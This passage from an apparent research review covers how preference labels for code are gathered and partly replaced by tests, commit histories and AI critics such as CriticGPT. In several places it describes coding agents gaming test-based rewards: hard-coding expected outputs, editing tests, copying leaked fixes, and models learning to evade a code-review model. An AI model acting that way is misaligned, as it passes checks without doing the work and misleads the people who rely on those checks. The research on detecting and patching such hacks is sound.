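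Yuan and colleagues showed workers five examples that experts had labelled and explained. They mixed in a small set of clips with expert answers as honeypots, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also reviewed incoming labels and rewrote the instructions when they saw a common misunderstanding.

In a driving task where a car turns left across traffic, adding the examples to the written instructions significantly improved the accuracy of crowd labels, measured against experts' labels. Adding the filter brought agreement with the experts to 98%, though some of that gain is a selection effect, because the filter removes people who disagree with the experts. Still, driving policies trained on the crowd's labels succeeded in 71% of attempts across three tasks, about the same as the 70% achieved with a carefully designed reward formula.

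Code projects could copy most of this cheaply. Five worked examples would have been a good place to explain the default-list bug to annotators. The filter would transfer less well, because almost anyone can see that a car has crashed, while code honeypots have to cover every language and kind of bug on which the project wants to trust its annotators.

### What has been tested on code

Hardly any of these methods has been tested on preference labels for code:

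| Method | Tested on | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| One label or three (Chen and colleagues) | Language tasks | People |
| Dawid–Skene for preferences (Huang and colleagues) | General chat | People |
| Reliability from single labels (Cao and colleagues) | General chat | People and models |
| *Crowd-PrefRL* | Simulated robots | Simulated people |
| Labelling until confident | Images | Simulated people |
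| *RLTHF* | Chat and summaries | People, partly flipped by a model |
| *Uni-RLHF* | Robots, driving and games | People |

The closest applications to code involve language models or programs instead of human annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine two language models' classifications of code comments, starting from 400 human labels. *ExeCRE* applied a related method to programs. cRLHF did weight students' votes on code, but Wong and Tan didn't report whether the weighting made the labels more accurate.

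A reasonable starting split for 3,000 labels on code would be 200 honeypots, 2,300 new pairs labelled once by someone who knows the language, and 500 second opinions. Half of the second opinions could go to pairs where a first reward model contradicts the label, and the other half to randomly chosen pairs to measure agreement. These proportions are guesses, and the right ones depend on how often programmers make the same mistakes.

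CodePrefBench could help measure that. Researchers could use its developers' individual votes, about 200 per person on pairs with known answers, to compare a single developer, a majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method on the same code. They could also count how often two developers were both wrong about the same pair, without training a model.

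## Replacing some human labels with tests, commit histories and AI critics

A project can also reduce the number of human labels it needs by getting the same information from other sources. Running a program often shows whether it works, and a commit history shows which code developers chose to replace. When people have to judge code, a model can learn more from a written comment than from a preference label, and a second model can point out bugs the reviewers would have missed.

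### Tests as the reward

At Meta, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, improved the code of Llama 3.1 models without collecting any preference labels. They took about 12,700 problems from programming contests, which already came with tests, and trained the models like this:

1. The model writes a program, and a small set of public tests checks it.
2. If a public test fails, the model sees the error and tries again, up to three attempts in all.
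3. Once the program passes the public tests or the attempts run out, a further set of private tests helps decide the reward. The reward is 1 if every test passes and −1 if any fails.
4. PPO updates the model with this reward.

The private tests are necessary because the error messages can reveal the expected outputs. Without private tests, a model could earn the reward with a program that simply hard-codes those outputs.

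Training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's success rate within three attempts from 27.5% to 40.1% on 165 new problems. Most of this gain came from learning to use the error messages. With three independent attempts and no messages, the rate rose only from 26.2% to 30.3%. When the researchers substituted errors from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired their programs much less reliably. The gain was also smaller, from 50.3% to 54.5%, when the model could make 100 attempts and submit ten programs, and Gehring and colleagues think the training had made its programs less varied.

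Agents that edit whole repositories now train in a similar way. *CodeMidas* (2026) rewards them with automatically generated tests and uses no reward model. But generated tests can be wrong, according to *Themis*, because the methods for writing them often treat an answer as correct if several generated programs agree on it.

Tests also require code that runs. Liu and colleagues point out that a program may need particular hardware or exact versions of other software, which are hard to work out from the code. Real code is rarely self-contained, so a model trained only on self-contained exercises learns from an unrepresentative sample of programming. And tests can't settle most questions of readability or design.

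Incomplete tests are a bigger problem for agents than for models that write short functions. A test-based reward depends only on the final state of the repository, and *The Verification Horizon* lists several ways an agent can pass the tests without solving the task: it can find the original fix in leaked project data, change the tests, or fit its code to the tests it can see. If it copies the original fix, the code may be correct, so stricter tests would not catch the problem and someone would have to check the steps the agent took.

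*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that patches such loopholes during training. A model that exploits a loophole keeps its reward, so training gives it no incentive to hide the exploit, and the system then fixes the loophole for later attempts. In 20 controlled experiments, this cut cumulative reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new tasks the model solved within eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Penalising suspicious output, filtering it out and strengthening the tests beforehand all worked less well.

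These effects are far larger than the one Zhang found between weak and strict tests on MBPP, probably because an agent working in a repository can discover tricks that work on many tasks.

Tests can also select programs for a model to imitate, which may be a better use of them than making preference pairs. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred program. Suppose a model writes three programs with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the only label ranks the first above the second. Training could change the probabilities to 20%, 0% and 80%. This would satisfy the label completely, but it would make the preferred program less likely, and the model would be worse if the third program is broken.

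Training the model directly on the preferred program avoids this. Yin and colleagues conclude that this imitation is enough when someone can verify the best answer, as with correctness. They found that imitation followed by DPO works better for efficiency, where a program faster than the preferred one may exist.

### Commits as preference labels

Three annotators who don't know how Python handles default lists would all choose the faulty `add_tag` function from the previous section. A developer whose program starts mixing up its tags would eventually find the bug, replace the function and record the change as a commit, a saved edit with a short message. Storing the old version as rejected and the new one as chosen gives a correct preference label without asking an annotator.

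Unlike a hired annotator, the developer also knew the project and may have seen the code fail. If the change went through review, at least one other person accepted it.

But a commit can be a bad label. The new version may contain a worse bug that nobody has noticed yet. One commit may fix an error and rename twenty variables, and the label doesn't show which change was the improvement. The request may also have changed. If users decide that they want to keep duplicate tags after all, the developer will remove code that was right the day before. And a change that makes a program faster can make it harder to read, so the label needs to specify what improved.

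CodeFavor, the training method that Liu and colleagues published with CodePrefBench, was an early attempt to deal with this. They gave 22,469 Python commits to Llama-3-70B, which explained each change, rejected those without a clear purpose, and rewrote each of the rest as a pair of programs with a request and a criterion, producing 20,641 pairs. The filter removed only 8% of the commits, so it can't have been very strict. Because the model rewrote the code, the developer never compared exactly these two programs.

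Liu and colleagues made another 41,595 pairs without commits. A small model, Llama-3-8B, wrote programs, and the 70-billion-parameter model criticised and revised them. The revision then counted as the preferred version. They used both sets to train models that compare two programs. The table shows the effect on one of them, Mistral Nemo, when its only output is a choice between A and B:

| Training data | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
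|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 69.7% | 82.9% |
| Commits | 54.5% | 79.3% | 96.1% |
| Model critiques | 59.8% | 70.5% | 95.7% |
| Average of the two trained models | 58.0% | 76.1% | 96.6% |
| Majority vote of three developers | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |

Commits helped with efficiency but hardly at all with correctness. Critiques helped more with correctness, but the trained models still scored much closer to guessing than to the developers. The usefulness of the critiques also depended on the model that wrote them. When Llama-3-8B criticised its own programs, training raised the average over the three properties only from 68.0% to 68.2%.

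*Themis* applies the idea on a much larger scale. Its training set has more than 350,000 code preferences, of which 126,586 come from commits. The rest include pairs from a code-search dataset, programs with bugs that a model planted, and fast and slow solutions to contest problems. The researchers selected the commits with a series of filters:

1. Keep commits that change a single file in an openly licensed project.
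2. Find likely improvements from their messages, using search terms such as "memory leak" or "sql injection" to train a classifier for each criterion.
3. Keep only commits that nobody reverted and that belonged to a merged pull request, meaning a proposed change that the project accepted. The project must have at least 15 stars on GitHub, five contributors and ten reported issues.
4. Have several language models rate how much the change improves the criterion and whether it does anything else, and drop changes with mixed or unclear purposes.
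5. Have a model write a request that the code could answer.

These filters deal with most of the problems above, but not unnoticed bugs. They also assume that the old and new versions answer the same request, which a model invented afterwards. All the training commits date from before March 2019, so people almost certainly wrote them. Newer commits would increasingly reflect the output of coding tools rather than human preferences.

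The resulting reward models score well on the project's own benchmark of about 8,900 pairs in eight languages. The table compares the largest one with Athene-RM-70B, the best earlier model overall. The last column, calculated from the benchmark's composition, gives the share of pairs that came from the same commit filters as the training data.

| Criterion | Themis, 32 billion parameters | Athene-RM-70B | Pairs from the commit filters |
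|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 94% | 88% | 17% |
| Speed | 85% | 67% | 18% |
| Memory use | 95% | 77% | 87% |
| Readability and maintainability | 88% | 75% | 91% |
| Security | 95% | 78% | 78% |

The training commits came from different projects and earlier years, so the model hadn't seen the test pairs. But for the last three criteria it was mostly predicting which commits the same filters would accept, which probably inflates its lead. The result for speed is more convincing because most of those pairs came from elsewhere, although the model had trained on other parts of some of those datasets.

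A harder test used pairs of correct and incorrect programs that had been altered to mislead judges. The model picked the correct program in 81% to 83% of the pairs, depending on the language. This was the best result, but it was well below the model's 94% on ordinary correctness pairs, and that gap could allow reward hacking. *Themis* tests how well its reward models rank finished programs, but doesn't use them to tune a code model. Its ablations vary the criteria and languages but not the sources, so they don't show how much the commits contributed.

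### Written comments instead of clicks

In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain what was wrong with a program instead of choosing the better of two programs. In one example, a program should add the three smallest positive numbers in a list, but it adds the three smallest numbers overall. The annotator wrote that it had to ignore zero and negative numbers.

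The model, CodeGen-Mono, had 6.1 billion parameters and wrote 30 programs for each MBPP task. For 321 tasks, none of the programs worked. Paid annotators chose one failing program per task, explained what was wrong with it and repaired it with as few edits as possible. Chen and colleagues kept 195 of these annotations after checking them. Each took 27 minutes on average and cost $23, for a total of about $4,500.

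The researchers used 44 annotations to train a copy of the code model to repair a faulty program using a human comment. This copy then attempted repairs for another 128 tasks, again using human comments, and produced at least one working program for 78 of them. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on those 78 programs rather than on the comments.

The model's pass@1 on 100 other tasks rose from 26% to 36%. Fine-tuning on the annotators' own repairs gave 33%, and fine-tuning on the benchmark's reference solutions gave only 22%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference solutions were too unlike what the model would have written. A ten-point gain is large for 122 comments, but with 100 test tasks, the difference between 36% and 33% could easily be chance.

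So few comments were enough partly because tests checked every repair. If an annotator misdiagnosed a bug, the $23 spent on the comment was wasted, but the repair would usually fail the tests and be left out of the training data.

Comments from GPT-3.5 were much less useful. The model trained on the resulting repairs reached 25% at best, no better than without training. In a sample of 50 comments, all on faulty programs, GPT-3.5 found nothing to correct in 14% of cases and gave irrelevant feedback in 8%.

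Chen and colleagues expected this gap to narrow, and researchers soon automated both parts of the work. CodeFavor used a model to write the critiques and revisions, while RLEF used error messages as feedback. Error messages accurately report what happened, but they don't explain the programmer's underlying mistake, such as forgetting about negative numbers.

### A critic for the annotators

OpenAI instead used written criticism to help the people who judge the code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to comment on specific lines of ChatGPT's programs.

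Paid contractors inserted subtle errors into the programs and described each one, so that the bugs would be known in advance. They had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program, and they agreed with each other more because they knew where the bug was. A reward model was trained on these ratings, and PPO tuned the critic to score well with it.

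Longer critiques find more bugs but also make more false claims. To control this, CriticGPT produces 28 candidate critiques for each program and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

Raising λ favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value of λ would produce the best training labels, because finding out would require collecting a separate dataset for each value.

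CriticGPT was compared with human reviewers from the group that labels ChatGPT's training data. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT without special training still caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

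The inserted bugs favour CriticGPT, which had trained on similar ones. ChatGPT had no such training but still outperformed the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people working alone wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than the human reviewers did. One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`, and checked whether the path began with that text. CriticGPT correctly identified that another folder whose name started the same way would pass the check. It then listed as a problem that the function opened files only for reading, although the task didn't require any other kind of access.

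Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but less often added their own. Together, the reviewers and CriticGPT wrote critiques about as complete as CriticGPT's alone, with fewer invented bugs. The reviewers therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, and when CriticGPT missed a bug, they probably missed it too.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison overstates the critic's contribution, because the reviewers saw only answers in which the critic had reported a problem,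 and a confident critique can lead a reviewer to find fault.

In the experiment closest to preference labelling, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard contest problem was correct. The critic didn't help them significantly. The researchers had sampled many programs to find convincing wrong answers but gave the critic only one attempt at each, and it usually failed to spot the bug. They also never trained a code model on labels made with the critic's help, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into labels.

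### Model critics and judges in 2026

OpenAI has since moved this kind of criticism from labelling to everyday code review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that coding systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that a model reviews every pull request inside the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The model works much better when it has access to the whole repository instead of only the changed lines.

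A positive reaction shows that a comment was welcome, but the review may still have missed bugs. The code-writing model and the reviewer are both versions of Codex, so they may miss the same bugs. Trębacz warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to get around its checks.

How well model judges appear to perform in 2026 depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. Current models made few mistakes on short programs in Farrag's study, but judges still often mispredict people's votes on BigCodeReward and weigh qualities such as clarity differently than developers do.

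*Themis* found even weaker results for open models that write out an assessment before giving a score. A 32-billion-parameter NVIDIA model of this type averaged 72%, and only 57% on readability. A 14-billion-parameter one averaged 45%, which is worse than guessing. Scores can fall this low because a model that rates programs in words or whole numbers often gives both the same rating, and a tie doesn't identify the better program. Reward models that output a precise number, including much smaller ones, did better. The comparison doesn't include the strongest commercial models, so it is little evidence of what the best judges can do.

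Most reward models in that comparison also did worse on code from real commits than on contest problems. Good evidence for model judges therefore comes mainly from short, runnable programs, which tests can already check. Much less is known about how well model judges assess long programs that are hard to run, where a reliable judge would save the most human work.

### What is left for people

One could argue from this evidence that people are needed only to judge taste and check the machines. The developers in CodePrefBench sometimes preferred a broken program even in short exercises, and the people compared with CriticGPT missed bugs after 50 minutes of work. Liu and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs about 120,000 times as much as one by their small trained model. There seems to be little reason to keep paying generalists to look for ordinary bugs in short programs.

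The opposing argument is that all these substitutes depend on human judgement. People wrote the contest problems and made the commits. CriticGPT was trained on contractors' ratings of critiques, and contractors' ratings also showed that it had succeeded. On this view, human labels remain the standard, and the substitutes are attempts to predict them more cheaply.

That second argument goes too far when applied to correctness. Liu and colleagues used tests as the standard for judging developers, and when people vote that a function works but it fails a test, the test result usually takes precedence. People still decide what the function should do, but they do so once, when they write the request or the tests, rather than in thousands of comparisons.

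The argument is right about taste. If a judge prefers a different web page from the one most developers would rather use, it is wrong by definition. No test or stronger model can prove the developers wrong, so the only way to measure the judge is to check how well it predicts their votes. This requires fresh votes from time to time, because preferences change and models learn to exploit old votes.

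Human annotators are hard to use as auditors of a model judge that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of programs, and an annotator who audits it is wrong about 5%, independently. Out of 1,000 programs, the annotator will correctly overrule the judge on about 9.5 and wrongly overrule it on about 49.5. The annotator is then wrong in about five out of six disagreements, and replacing the judge's verdicts with the annotator's would make the labels worse.

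The audit can still work if somebody investigates each of the 59 disagreements by running the program and writing new tests for it. That would take a skilled engineer a few days, compared with several weeks to examine all 1,000 programs as carefully. Checking only the disagreements won't find bugs that both the judge and the annotator missed, so the engineer should also examine a random sample of the programs on which they agreed.
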